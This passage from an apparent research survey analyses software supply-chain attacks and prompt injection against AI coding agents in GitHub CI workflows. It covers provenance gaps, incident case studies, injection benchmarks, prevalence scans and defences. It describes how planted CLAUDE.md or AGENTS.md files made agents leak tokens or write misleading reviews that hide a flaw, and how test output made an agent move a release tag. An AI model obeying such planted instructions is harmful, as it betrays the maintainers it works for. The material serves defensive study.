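| Somebody looks for a successful run of the release workflow | Yes, there was no run | Only if the run failed |
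| Somebody rebuilds the package from the source and compares the results | Yes, if the build is reproducible | Yes, if the build is reproducible and the rebuild doesn't use the poisoned cache |

A reproducible build always gives the same output for the same source, but many projects don't have one. Scanning the package for malicious code might catch either release, regardless of its signatures. For a release from the genuine workflow, though, a scanner would have to rely more on the package's contents, because there would be no unusual publisher or missing attestation like those that helped expose the Cline release.

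The compromise of Axios, a popular JavaScript library, in March 2026 resembles the stolen-token case. The Hacker News (2026) reports that attackers hijacked the maintainer's npm account and published two malicious versions. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group. An anonymous blog, AutoDoc Security Notes, adds that the malicious versions had no provenance, unlike legitimate ones, so a check for an attestation could have caught them. The blog is a weak source, but missing provenance is consistent with an upload from outside the project's workflow.

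### Valid attestations on malicious TanStack packages

The TanStack attack is closer to the release built from altered files. It is not known to have involved prompt injection. It began with a workflow that used `pull_request_target` and ran a fork's code with the repository's rights. The attacker's code poisoned the build cache, and the release workflow later restored the altered files. This let the attacker run code on the release runner and take the workflow's identity token from memory.

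The attacker then published directly to npm, so the workflow didn't need to reach its own publishing step. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that all 84 versions appeared within six minutes. The malware later spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the names of the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath.

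The attestations correctly identified TanStack's repository, its release workflow and its main branch, so comparing them with the expected values would not have raised suspicion. But both workflow runs that published malicious packages had ended in failure. A test had caught a problem, but the packages were already on npm. SLSA argues that an alert for packages published during failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes. Standard provenance tools don't check whether the run succeeded, and an attacker who avoided breaking the tests would not have triggered such an alert.

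SLSA places npm's built-in provenance at Build Level 2 and rejects several reports that the packages had Level 3 attestations. At Level 2, a hosted service performs the build and authenticates the provenance record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and prevent them from accessing its signing keys. SLSA concludes that a Level 3 system would have prevented the cache poisoning.

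That conclusion is correct but nearly true by definition, since a system that lets one build poison another's cache doesn't meet Level 3. To get that isolation on GitHub, according to SLSA, developers have to build through a shared reusable workflow instead of writing their own, so they must trust whoever controls the shared one. Level 3 also doesn't cover the unsafe `pull_request_target` workflow, which an attacker could still use to steal other credentials. The read-only cache default that GitHub introduced about six weeks after the attack addresses the poisoning more directly.

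Worty and Madder did not demonstrate the last steps of their path to Codex. If those steps had worked, the malicious package would presumably have had a valid attestation too, because the attacker would have used the identity that npm trusts.

### When the source or the branch is wrong

Rebuilding a package from its source helps only if the source is clean. *NPM Malware Compromises keyv and cacheable with 500M+ Weekly Downloads* (Raj, 2026) describes an August 2026 campaign that began when a commit to a project's main branch added malicious files and an installation script. The project's trusted publishing pipeline then released them with valid provenance. An independent rebuild from that commit would have produced the same malicious package, so somebody would have had to notice the change in the source.

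The campaign then spread to other maintainers' packages, mostly through stolen npm tokens, and these later versions typically had no provenance. Raj thinks most of the tokens came from build runners that had installed a poisoned package. By the evening of 4 August, European time, Raj's company, Endor Labs, had verified 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages and expected the total to grow. Checking for missing attestations could have caught many of the later versions, at least for packages that normally had them. It would have missed the first wave, whose packages had about 515 million weekly downloads in total and accounted for most of the traffic.

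In an attack on Red Hat in June, the attestations did contain a usable warning. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) reports that attackers used a compromised maintainer account to put a counterfeit release workflow on short-lived branches. The workflow published more than 30 packages containing a credential-stealing worm. npm accepted them because it checked the name of the workflow file but not the branch, and the protection on the main branch did not apply.

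The provenance accurately recorded the temporary branch, but, as Proulx puts it, "nobody checked". Comparing the branch with the one used for earlier releases would have exposed these packages but found nothing wrong at TanStack. When a maintainer sets up trusted publishing from GitHub, npm requires the repository and workflow file but has no field for a branch. Specifying a GitHub environment, which can require approval before a job runs, is optional.

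Attackers continued to publish packages with valid records after the summer. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports that the security company CloudSEK linked a September campaign to another compromised npm package with valid trusted-publishing provenance. A valid attestation is still useful because it rules out a simple upload from elsewhere with a stolen token. It should count as evidence of how the package was released, not of whether it is safe.

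### A trusted name that somebody else could claim

Trusted publishing also depends on npm correctly identifying the repository. In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed a flaw that could have let a stranger publish new versions of somebody else's package without stealing a credential or running code in the project's automation.

GitHub gives every repository a permanent number, but npm initially recorded only its name. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, someone else could sometimes claim the old name. npm would then accept that person's workflow as the authorised one. Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that Bloom tested this from start to finish with packages and repositories it controlled.

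Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages with over a million downloads a month in total, or several hundred each on average. GitHub already retires some popular repository names, and Bloom says it counted only packages whose old names were available. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that the registered repository must never have published a version of the package, a condition Zorz leaves out. After a first successful release, npm used the permanent number. The flaw therefore affected only trusted publishing arrangements that maintainers had set up but not used.

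A malicious release made this way would have had a valid attestation for the attacker's repository. Because that repository would have had the same name as the one the maintainer originally registered, a user who compared only names might not have noticed, though one who knew the project had moved could have spotted the old name.

GitHub had already recognised the same weakness in its identity tokens for cloud services. In April, GitHub (2026) announced that these tokens would include permanent repository and owner numbers, because the new owner of a recycled name could otherwise obtain the old owner's access. Bloom reported the npm flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. The fix came on 2 October. Bloom says six follow-up messages after 8 July went unanswered.

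npm says a new trusted publishing arrangement now expires unless the project publishes within two days. The first release binds the arrangement to the repository's "immutable identity". GitHub told Zorz that this limits the risk of trusting a name that changes ownership. Golan Myers, the Bloom researcher who described the flaw, says nobody knows whether an attacker used it before the fix.

### OpenAI's signing certificates

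A registry can cancel a stolen token without asking users to do anything. Replacing a signing certificate can be more disruptive because it affects programs already on users' machines, as OpenAI found twice in the spring of 2026.

On 31 March, a GitHub Actions workflow that OpenAI used to sign its macOS apps downloaded and ran one of the malicious Axios versions. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says the workflow had access to the certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI and the Atlas browser. It also had access to material for notarization, Apple's process for checking software distributed outside its app store. OpenAI traced the exposure to a reference that could move to new code without review, and to the lack of a waiting period before the workflow accepted new packages.

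OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the certificate reached the job. It replaced the certificate anyway. Mac users had until 8 May to update, after which older versions would lose support and might stop working.

An attacker with the certificate could have made other software appear to come from OpenAI. To limit this risk, OpenAI arranged for Apple to refuse to notarize new software signed with the old certificate. macOS would then block such software by default, though a user could override the warning. OpenAI also reviewed past notarizations and found no unexpected ones.

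Even if the certificate never leaves the runner, malicious code in a signing workflow might alter an app before the workflow signs it, and the altered app would then have a genuine signature. OpenAI therefore also checked its published software for unauthorised changes and reported finding none.

OpenAI replaced its signing certificates a second time after the TanStack attack. Malware reached two employees' devices and, through them, gained access to some internal code repositories that contained signing certificates. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the attackers took "limited credential material", but it doesn't specify whether that included the certificates. After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun introducing waiting periods for new packages, but the two devices did not have them yet. Mac users had to update again by 12 June. OpenAI again found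 no malicious software signed with its certificates.

Neither incident is known to have begun with prompt injection. The Axios attackers started with a maintainer's npm account, and the TanStack attackers with an unsafe workflow. Both cases show that malicious code from a supplier can come close to a company's signing keys, but they are not evidence that an outsider can get that close by manipulating an AI agent.

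The public accounts of the Cline attack and of the researchers' attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google, GitHub and OpenAI include no case of someone misusing a signing key after a prompt injection, though unpublished cases may exist. OpenAI could check notarization records for misuse, but a project that keeps its signing key as an ordinary secret may have no outside record of what someone signed with it.

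Looking for a stolen long-term signing key may also fail to reveal a compromised npm package. At TanStack, the attacker used the workflow's short-lived identity to obtain valid signatures on the attestations, so they didn't need to steal a stored key. If an attack that began with an agent reached a similar release workflow, its most important result could be a compromised package that was correctly signed without any key being stolen.

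## Experiments on live build systems

Controlled experiments include failed attempts as well as successful ones, unlike most of the disclosures. Isbarov and colleagues ran their experiments on GitHub's real automation using GitInject, a framework they built for attacking agentic workflows in temporary repositories.

### A new repository for every run

For each run, GitInject creates a public repository, installs a workflow with any secrets it needs, and submits a pull request, issue or comment containing planted instructions. GitHub starts the workflow on a real runner, where the agent uses a commercial model. Afterward, GitInject records the outcome and deletes the repository. The researchers owned every repository and paid for every model call, so they didn't put anyone else's project at risk.

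For most attacks, a program determined success by checking the state of the repository, for example by looking for a token in a public comment, so a manipulated agent couldn't distort the result by misreporting what it did. This method doesn't work for attacks meant to make a code review miss a flaw. For those, a language model graded the review, and the researchers checked every verdict they reported.

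Researchers tested eleven attacks on workflows for agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and ran each attack five times with each model they tried it on. They used the providers' published example workflows and changed only Google's, adding a `pull_request_target` trigger so that pull requests from forks could reach its secrets. Google documents this option with a security warning.

None of the workflows required a maintainer's approval to run. If a project requires approval for each outsider's run, maintainers can stop these attacks by refusing, but a run they approve is as exposed as one that needed no approval.

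Not every attack suits every workflow. The researchers tried 23 combinations of the two, and 15 succeeded with at least one model. Four of those 15 only increased the owner's bill by giving the agent a very long text to process, which cost $1.11 in one measured run. The other 19 combinations targeted credentials, private information or the agent's review, and 11 succeeded.

### Pull request text and configuration files

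Configuration-file injection targets the file that maintainers use to instruct a coding agent (CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, AGENTS.md for Codex and GEMINI.md for Gemini CLI). A workflow that reviews a pull request often fetches the project with the proposed changes applied. If those changes add or edit the configuration file, the agent loads the attacker's version before it starts the review.

| Model | Attacks that worked through pull request or issue text | Attacks that worked through a configuration file |
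|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Excluding the attack on the owner's bill, six of the nine models resisted every instruction in pull request and issue text, but seven of the nine followed both configuration files. The best evidence comes from paired tests that kept the model, workflow and instruction the same and changed only the instruction's location. The seven models that followed the files had 14 such pairs. In ten of them, the instruction worked in the file but not in the pull request text. In the other four, it worked in both.

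Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview revealed its model key in all five runs when the request was in the configuration file, but never when the same request was in the pull request's text.

Another attack needed no credential or command. The pull request contained a security module with a subtle flaw and a configuration file that excluded flaws of that kind from the review. Claude, the reviewer, commented on other matters and described the flawed part as properly handled. Without the file, Claude reported the flaw. A maintainer who relied on the misleading review might merge the flaw into the project's source code.

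Such consistent results could mean that the attacks depended on their exact wording. To check this, the researchers had another model rewrite two of the attacks ten ways each, then tested the new versions on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every rewritten configuration file worked, and every rewritten pull request text failed.

The same two attacks on Claude Code also worked through a configuration file in every run on GitLab, another code-hosting service, and on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stealing a token through the pull request's text also worked every time on Hugging Face, but never on GitHub or GitLab. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives the pull request's text the same authority as the configuration file, but they didn't confirm this.

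### Why the surrounding software shares the blame

The model decides whether to refuse a suspicious request in a pull request, but the software around it determines which files count as the owner's instructions. Anthropic's action tells the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md, even if a stranger wrote the version on the runner. Making the model better at resisting pull request text therefore doesn't prevent attacks through CLAUDE.md.

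A model can't identify who wrote a file once the software has loaded it, but it may still detect that the contents are suspicious. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both file attacks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused a planted configuration file in the hackerbot-claw campaign. Isbarov and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that a model cannot distinguish an attacker's loaded file from the owner's.

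Judging the file by its contents works better for some instructions than for others. A request to publish a credential looks wrong whoever makes it, but an instruction to leave certain flaws to someone else could well be genuine, and a model that ignored it would sometimes disobey the real maintainers. Software could avoid this problem by loading the file only from the default branch, which strangers can't change.

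Maintainers also cannot count on the next model to fix the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Google model tested, followed the instructions in both files. The experiments don't show why it behaved differently from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Providers also keep adding new kinds of configuration file, which the researchers did not test.

The Claude and Codex review workflows ran on the ordinary pull request trigger. The researchers argue that this trigger's protection is weaker than it seems, because the attacker directs the agent with words and doesn't need to run any code. That is true where the agent runs, but the agent can't start without a model key, which a fork's pull request normally can't reach. An outsider could therefore use this route only where a project has made the key available to such runs. GitHub's 2026 changes to `pull_request_target` should make that rarer.

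### What simulated tests missed

Most earlier tests of prompt injection used simulations, in which the model outputs a command and the test program returns an invented result instead of running it. Simulations are inexpensive and safe, but they leave out most of the runner. To measure the effect of this omission, Isbarov and colleagues adapted ten attack tasks for three simulators (AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu) and compared the results with live runs.

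The experiments compared 69 attack channels, each combining one attack task, one model and one job for the agent, such as reviewing a pull request. On GitHub, 14 of these channels led to a successful attack.

| Simulator | Real attacks detected | Real attacks missed | False alarms | Agreement with live results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 8 of 55 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
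| ToolEmu | 0 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

A missed attack, or false negative, is one that worked on GitHub although the simulator classed the channel as safe. A simulator could miss an attack even when the model obeyed the attacker. For example, the simulators did not reproduce leftover tokens like the one on the runner in Google's triage workflow, so an agent that looked for one found nothing and the simulator recorded a failed attack.

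AgentDojo also gave false alarms, predicting that some attacks would succeed. These attacks failed on GitHub because the agent's sandbox hid the credential or the network blocked the data from leaving.

The agreement rates of 74% to 80% are misleading because most of the attacks failed. Someone who predicted failure for all 69 channels without running a test would have been right 55 times, or 79.7%. InjecAgent and ToolEmu got exactly this score by detecting nothing. AgentDojo was the only one to detect any real attacks, but it scored lower because eight of its 12 warnings were false.

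The miss rates don't apply to simulation in general. Six of the ten attack tasks relied on something that exists only on a real runner, which put the simulators at a disadvantage. The researchers acknowledge that these simulators weren't designed for CI/CD and that a simulator with a more realistic runner would do better. The 14 successes also come from a small set of attacks repeated across models, so they are weaker evidence than 14 unrelated attacks would be.

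Still, a maintainer who approved an agent based on such a simulation could make the same mistake as with an agent-only threat model, because neither would include a token that another step had left on the runner.

### Larger tests and newer models

GitInject's tests are already out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two models on 9 November that the experiments did not include. Other tests cover many more attacks and some newer models, but they measure the model's resistance and don't run a live build system.

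In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. To win, a participant usually had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the coding scenarios, which included reviews of pull requests, 2.51% of attempts succeeded.

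These averages understate the risk from an attacker who already has a working injection. Opus 4.5 had the best result in the competition, but it obeyed the injected issue title in every one of Khan's tests on a copy of Cline's repository. The competition's success rate includes failed attempts by people searching for a wording that works, and an attacker who has found such a wording can reuse it. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again for the Claude and GPT models. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, at rates from 44% to 81%.

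More recent figures come from system cards, the reports developers publish with a new model on its abilities and risks. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark built from competition attacks. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, or 0.3% in coding scenarios. Among other companies' models, the most resistant was at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

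The scores depend heavily on the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the benchmark. The September card reports 4.8% for the same model, but by then the benchmark included 670 new attacks and the test conditions had changed.

Results also look much worse when the attacker can adapt. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, 56.87% of the attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. A filter that checks material before the agent acts on it cut the rate to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

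In the test without the filter, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests directly and followed none of the injected instructions. All the successful attacks came through answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic can use instead when a safety classifier suspects that a request involves hacking. This is a good sign for Fable 5.1, although the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous requests. The attack success rate for both models combined matters more to a maintainer, because a workflow that names one model may get an answer from another.

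Dziemian et al. and Anthropic both stress that their attackers had more information than real attackers usually do. Dziemian et al. call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message. But in a public repository, a stranger can often read the workflow file and practise on a copy, as Khan did, so some of that advantage is realistic. Training an automated attacker on the exact scenario is less realistic, and opening hundreds of strange issues on the real repository would probably attract attention.

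Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) makes the slightly weaker claim that it matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test reported. In tests without the usual production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic compared. Those requests came from the user, so the tests did not measure resistance to prompt injection, but the result could matter for configuration-file injection, where the harmful instruction appears to come from the agent's owner.

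*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that outsiders can attack an agent without planting instructions, by disguising false data as data the agent trusts. Most defences against injected instructions miss this kind of attack.

### What five failures can prove

On GitHub, each of GitInject's attacks worked with a given model either in all five runs or in none. Five runs leave a lot of uncertainty about the true success rate. The 95% confidence intervals that Isbarov and colleagues calculate extend up to 43.4% for five failures and down to 56.6% for five successes. An attack that works one time in ten would fail all five runs in about 59% of such experiments, but an outsider who can open issues freely could try it many more times.

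A failed attack is also weak evidence that the same agent will resist other requests. GitInject's attempts to obtain a token through issue text all failed against agents from Anthropic, Google and Cline, but issue text had worked on google/draco and in Khan's tests. Khan's issue title led the agent to install a package, which can look like ordinary maintenance, while GitInject's issue asked for the token itself. The wording and apparent purpose of a request may matter as much as where it appears.

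Some of the successful attacks may no longer work. The researchers reported them to the providers before publishing, and any of the products may have changed since.

The attacks in GitInject's scenarios end with a leaked credential, a list of private repositories, a misleading review or a larger bill. GitInject did not test whether an attacker could go on to poison a build cache, obtain a publication token or upload an altered package, so its results can't be used to estimate how often a manipulated agent would lead to a malicious release.

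The researchers came closest to reaching a release in an experiment that they left out of the eleven attacks. An agent assigned to repair failed tests read instructions planted in a test's output and moved a release tag to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. When the researchers repeated it from an outsider's fork, the agent's job never started because the workflow needed information about the pull request that GitHub doesn't supply for forks.

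## How common exploitable agentic workflows are

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues studied how many real projects have workflows that an outsider could exploit, which GitInject's experiments can't show. They searched 13,392 workflows from 10,792 GitHub repositories for places where an outsider's text could influence an AI model's work, and judged 496 of the workflows (about 3.7%) to be exploitable. But most of the 496 don't contain an agent that can use tools, and the study didn't check whether any of them could lead to a malicious release.

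### Following a stranger's text through a workflow

The researchers used taint analysis, an established way to find injection flaws by reading code without running it. The analysis marks all data that an outsider controls, follows it through the workflow, and gives a warning if any of it reaches a place where it could do harm.

Suppose a workflow sorts new issues, and a user opens one titled "The save button is too small". The analysis marks the title as untrusted because it comes from a stranger. The workflow copies the title into a variable and then into an agent's instructions, where the analysis gives a warning. The agent answers "design", and a script adds a label with that name to the issue. The analysis also marks the answer as untrusted, because a different title might have changed it, and gives a second warning when the answer reaches the script. This title is harmless, but someone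 else could submit a malicious one.

Wang and colleagues call the two patterns prompt-to-agent and prompt-to-script. In a prompt-to-agent flaw, the stranger's text can influence what an agent does with its own tools. In a prompt-to-script flaw, the text influences what the model writes, and a later script uses that output without checking it. This flaw can be exploited even if the model has no tools, because the script has the permissions. OpenAI's old labelling workflow for Codex, which the paper uses as its example, had both flaws.

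The analysis drops a warning if an effective check, such as a list of permitted users, keeps strangers from starting the model. Telling the model to ignore suspicious requests does not count as an effective check. Marked text reached a risky place in 881 workflows, and 362 of them had an effective check, which left 519 warnings.

### What the researchers confirmed

Wang and colleagues reviewed all 519 warnings by hand and rejected 23, which gives a precision of 95.6%. Other people had already reported 153 of the remaining 496 cases, but the maintainers had not fixed them. The other 343 were new.

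The researchers prioritized disclosing 187 of the new cases, which were in repositories with at least one star (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) or at least one successful workflow run. The other 156 were apparently in repositories with neither, so probably few people would notice an attack on them. But 102 of the 187 had no private channel for reporting a flaw. The researchers had received 26 replies by the time they wrote, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the cases. Two of the flaws received CVE numbers.

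The paper argues that the problem affects actively used projects, citing the roughly 421,000 stars that the 440 affected repositories have in total. This total is a poor guide to the typical affected repository, since the Codex repository alone has about 75,000. Of the 26 cases that received a reply, 11 were in repositories with over a thousand stars and 11 were in repositories with fewer than ten.

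### Most of the cases involve a model without tools

The risk varied greatly with the action that a project used to call the model.

| Action | Can the model use tools? | Workflows collected | Exploitable workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's AI inference action | No | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| Google's Gemini CLI action | Yes | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| Anthropic's base action for Claude Code | Yes | 227 | 20 | 9% |
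| OpenAI's Codex action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 3% |
| Anthropic's Claude Code action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

GitHub's inference action, which accounts for 79% of the exploitable cases, sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, so a workflow that uses only this action has no AI agent. One reason this share is so large is a template GitHub offered for summarising new issues, which unsafely pasted the model's summary into a command. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but projects that had copied the old version didn't get the correction automatically. The old version accounts for 93 of the 519 warnings.

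Only 103 cases involve a model with its own tools. Seven widely used agentic actions appear in about 6,800 of the collected workflows, so the exploitable share among workflows with a real agent is probably 1.5% or less. The denominator of the overall 3.7% figure is also questionable, because the researchers collected workflows that used any of 1,035 supposedly AI-related actions, mostly from a category in GitHub's marketplace. They found that 301 of the 1,033 actions with usable descriptions don't use a language model.

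Only 21 of these 1,033 actions explicitly controlled who could invoke them. This makes protection look rarer than it is, because the 21 include the Claude Code and Codex actions, which about 40% of the collected workflows use. These two also have the lowest shares in the table. The other three actions in the table have no such control, so each maintainer has to add one, and few do. Of the 362 workflows with an effective check, 335 relied at least partly on the action's own control, while only 56 had a check that the workflow's author had written.

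Multiplying the number of workflows in use by 3.7% would therefore give a misleading total. Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files that mention the Claude Code action. At 3.7%, about 1,100 of them would be exploitable, but at the study's rate for that action, about 75 would be.

### From a wrong label to code execution

The outcomes counted as "exploitable" vary widely. In 391 of the 496 cases, an outsider could influence changes on GitHub, such as labels, comments and edits to issues. Shell commands or other tools were involved in 307 cases, changes to files in 81, and sending data over the network in only four. These categories overlap, and the paper doesn't say in how many of the 307 cases the outsider could choose the command.

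Workflows that count as exploitable differ in how much harm they allow. In one of Google's example workflows, a model chose labels for a batch of issues and a script applied them. The script checked that the labels were valid but not that each issue belonged to the batch, so a stranger could have caused someone else's issue to be mislabeled. Google has fixed the example. GitHub's old summary template was more serious because it could have let a stranger run commands on the runner.

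The researchers confirmed each case in the 3.7% by reading the workflow. They did not attack these projects or count how often anyone else had, so the figure isn't an attack rate. An attack on a prompt-to-agent flaw succeeds only if the model follows the injected instructions, and many models in GitInject's experiments did not. Some workflows may also have failed every time they ran, or lacked a secret they needed.

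The percentage also doesn't count paths to a release, because the study excluded cache poisoning and sandbox escapes. A case that looks minor with those excluded could still be the start of a serious attack. For example, the paper describes the Codex labelling workflow as a risk to an agent and to issue labels, and six months later Worty and Madder described it as the first step in an attack on the Codex package.

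### What the analysis missed

Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, so it doesn't measure how many flaws were missed. To look for missed flaws, Wang and colleagues ran four other scanners on the same workflows, checked 400 of the alerts that only those scanners gave, and found 13 real flaws. At that rate, all such alerts would add fewer than 200 cases, some of them duplicates.

This check can't find flaws that all five scanners miss. The other four each raised between 831 and 2,079 alerts but caught at most 78 of the 496 confirmed cases and none of the prompt-to-script flaws, so they are a weak test of what the new analysis missed. Fares and colleagues found similar disagreement among nine scanners for ordinary workflow flaws, so any such estimate depends heavily on the tool used.

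A more serious gap is that the analysis follows text that the workflow copies into the agent's instructions, but not text that the agent looks up itself. Wang and colleagues even recommend giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with restricted commands. But Daelman found that a Claude Code agent open to everyone can leak a token even if it looks up the stranger's text itself. The 13 cases for Anthropic's main action could therefore be a large undercount. The analysis also doesn't mark configuration files as a source, although injection through them was the more reliable attack in GitInject's experiments.

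The study also found workflows by searching for the names of particular actions, but developers increasingly start agents in other ways. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) examined about 196,000 repositories in October. Dedicated actions accounted for 74% of new agentic workflows in the second quarter of 2025 but only 42% in the third quarter of 2026, so a search for action names now misses more than half of new agentic workflows. Most workflows without a dedicated action ran an agent's command-line program directly or used GitHub Agentic Workflows.

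### Other estimates from 2026

*GHAgentCI* is more recent than Wang and colleagues' study but doesn't test whether workflows are exploitable. It found that 85% of agentic workflows triggered by issues or comments restrict who can start them. Only 19% declare their token's permissions, so maintainers seem to rely mainly on preventing outsiders from starting workflows. Of the 327 agentic workflows that use `pull_request_target`, only 55% restrict who can start them.

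These figures look better than the 41% of risky workflows in which Wang and colleagues found an effective check, but the two studies measured different things. Ogenrwot and colleagues left general-purpose AI actions out of their analysis and included agents whose instructions contain no text from outsiders. They also warn that their data show only what a workflow file declares, not whether the workflow is secure. Such counts go out of date quickly, because an estimated 44% of repositories that adopt an agentic workflow have none a year later.

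*Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher estimate of 4,174 hijackable workflows among 112,568 in 55,684 repositories. This is also 3.7%, but the match is a coincidence because the 112,568 include ordinary workflows without any AI. Part of the difference comes from a broader definition of an attack, which includes cases where a trusted person has to start the agent. Wang and colleagues' analysis drops a warning if strangers can't start the agent.

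Even so, 4,174 is surprisingly high. It amounts to 7.5 hijackable workflows per 100 repositories, whereas Ogenrwot and colleagues found only 4.7 agentic workflows of any kind per 100 repositories seven months later. Fendley and colleagues looked only at repositories that had workflows, which explains some of the gap. Their sample may also have contained an unusually large number of agents. Until someone applies both methods to the same repositories, the figure is hard to use as an estimate for GitHub as a whole.

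Novee Security's June 2026 scan looked at ordinary workflows that pass a stranger's input to more privileged ones. SecurityWeek reports that Novee flagged 654 repositories and confirmed more than 300 as fully exploitable. According to UT Austin RSOC's *A free GitHub account was all it took*, Novee scanned roughly 30,000 "high-impact" repositories, so about 1% were confirmed as exploitable. For agents, Novee gave only a rough number in August. According to SC Media, it said that more than 100 public repositories had configurations similar to those it had attacked at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

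### How many of these projects publish packages

None of these scans counts the repositories that both have an exploitable agent and publish packages, and there appears to be no such count elsewhere. The closest substitute is *github actions security in python packages*, a May 2026 scan of Python projects that covers ordinary flaws and doesn't count agents. About 56,000 of the repositories it examined use the standard action for publishing to PyPI.

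The scan found about 21,000 repositories with a workflow that pasted text into a command in an unsafe way. In 1,396 of them, an outsider could control the text. Of these, 99 had workflows that started on events such as a new issue or comment, where the workflow can access secrets. Removing duplicates and checking permissions left ten repositories in which the same job held both a token that could change the repository and a stored PyPI credential.

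The last filter would have excluded a project like Cline, whose triage job held no publication token. For attacks that move between workflows, the more relevant count is the 1,348 repositories that had both a dangerous trigger and a cache that a less privileged job could poison. Like the scan's other figures, this is an upper limit from before GitHub changed its cache default. It also starts from a different flaw than the filtered count, so the two numbers are not the ends of a range. Still, counting only agents with a publication token in the same workflow would probably miss many projects where an attacker could reach a token in another workflow.

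Three weeks before the malicious release of elementary-data, the scanner had flagged the exact line that let the attacker in. But it missed a Mistral Python package that attackers compromised in May, because the step that uploaded the package was in a shared workflow in another repository.

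## Which defences break which step

Controlled tests of defences for agentic workflows mostly cover the first two stages of an attack, entry and code execution. Evidence for the later stages comes from real attacks or from reasoning about how the systems work.

| Stage | Defence | Evidence | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Only trusted people can start the agent | Controlled test | A faulty check, or a trusted person's stolen account |
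| Entry | The agent never sees instruction files from a pull request | Controlled test, for Markdown files only | Other file types, or instructions in ordinary text |
| Code execution | The agent has no shell commands | Controlled test; OpenAI's repair after a disclosure | A misleading review or a wrong label |
| Code execution | No copy of the repository token stays on the runner | Controlled test | Theft of other credentials |
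| Code execution | The runner can't contact unknown servers | Controlled test, indirectly | A leak through a GitHub comment |
| Move to a privileged workflow | Release workflows restore nothing from a shared cache | Cline's use after its incident | Other links between workflows |
| Publishing authority | Test and production releases have separate identities | Argument only | A takeover of the production workflow |
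| Publishing authority | Credentials expire within minutes | Real attacks, with mixed results | Use of a credential while it is valid |
| Publishing authority | The project revokes every exposed credential | Two incidents in which a project missed some | Theft of the replacements |
| Publishing authority | A person approves each publication | Argument only | Approval without a close look |
| Distribution | Users wait before installing a new version | Real attacks that somebody noticed within hours | Malware that nobody notices in time |

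### Tests on live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues ran nine of their GitInject attacks against seven defensive set-ups. They also gave the agent five ordinary review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or noticing outdated documentation, to see how much useful work each set-up prevented. They ran each attack and task five times.

| Set-up | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Tasks the agent still completed (of 5) |
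|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9 | 5 |
| Repository token not stored in the checkout | 6 | 5 |
| Fewer tools for the agent | 5 | 4 |
| Markdown files removed from the checkout | 3 | 4 |
| Only trusted authors can start the agent | 0 | 4 |
| Agent can advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |
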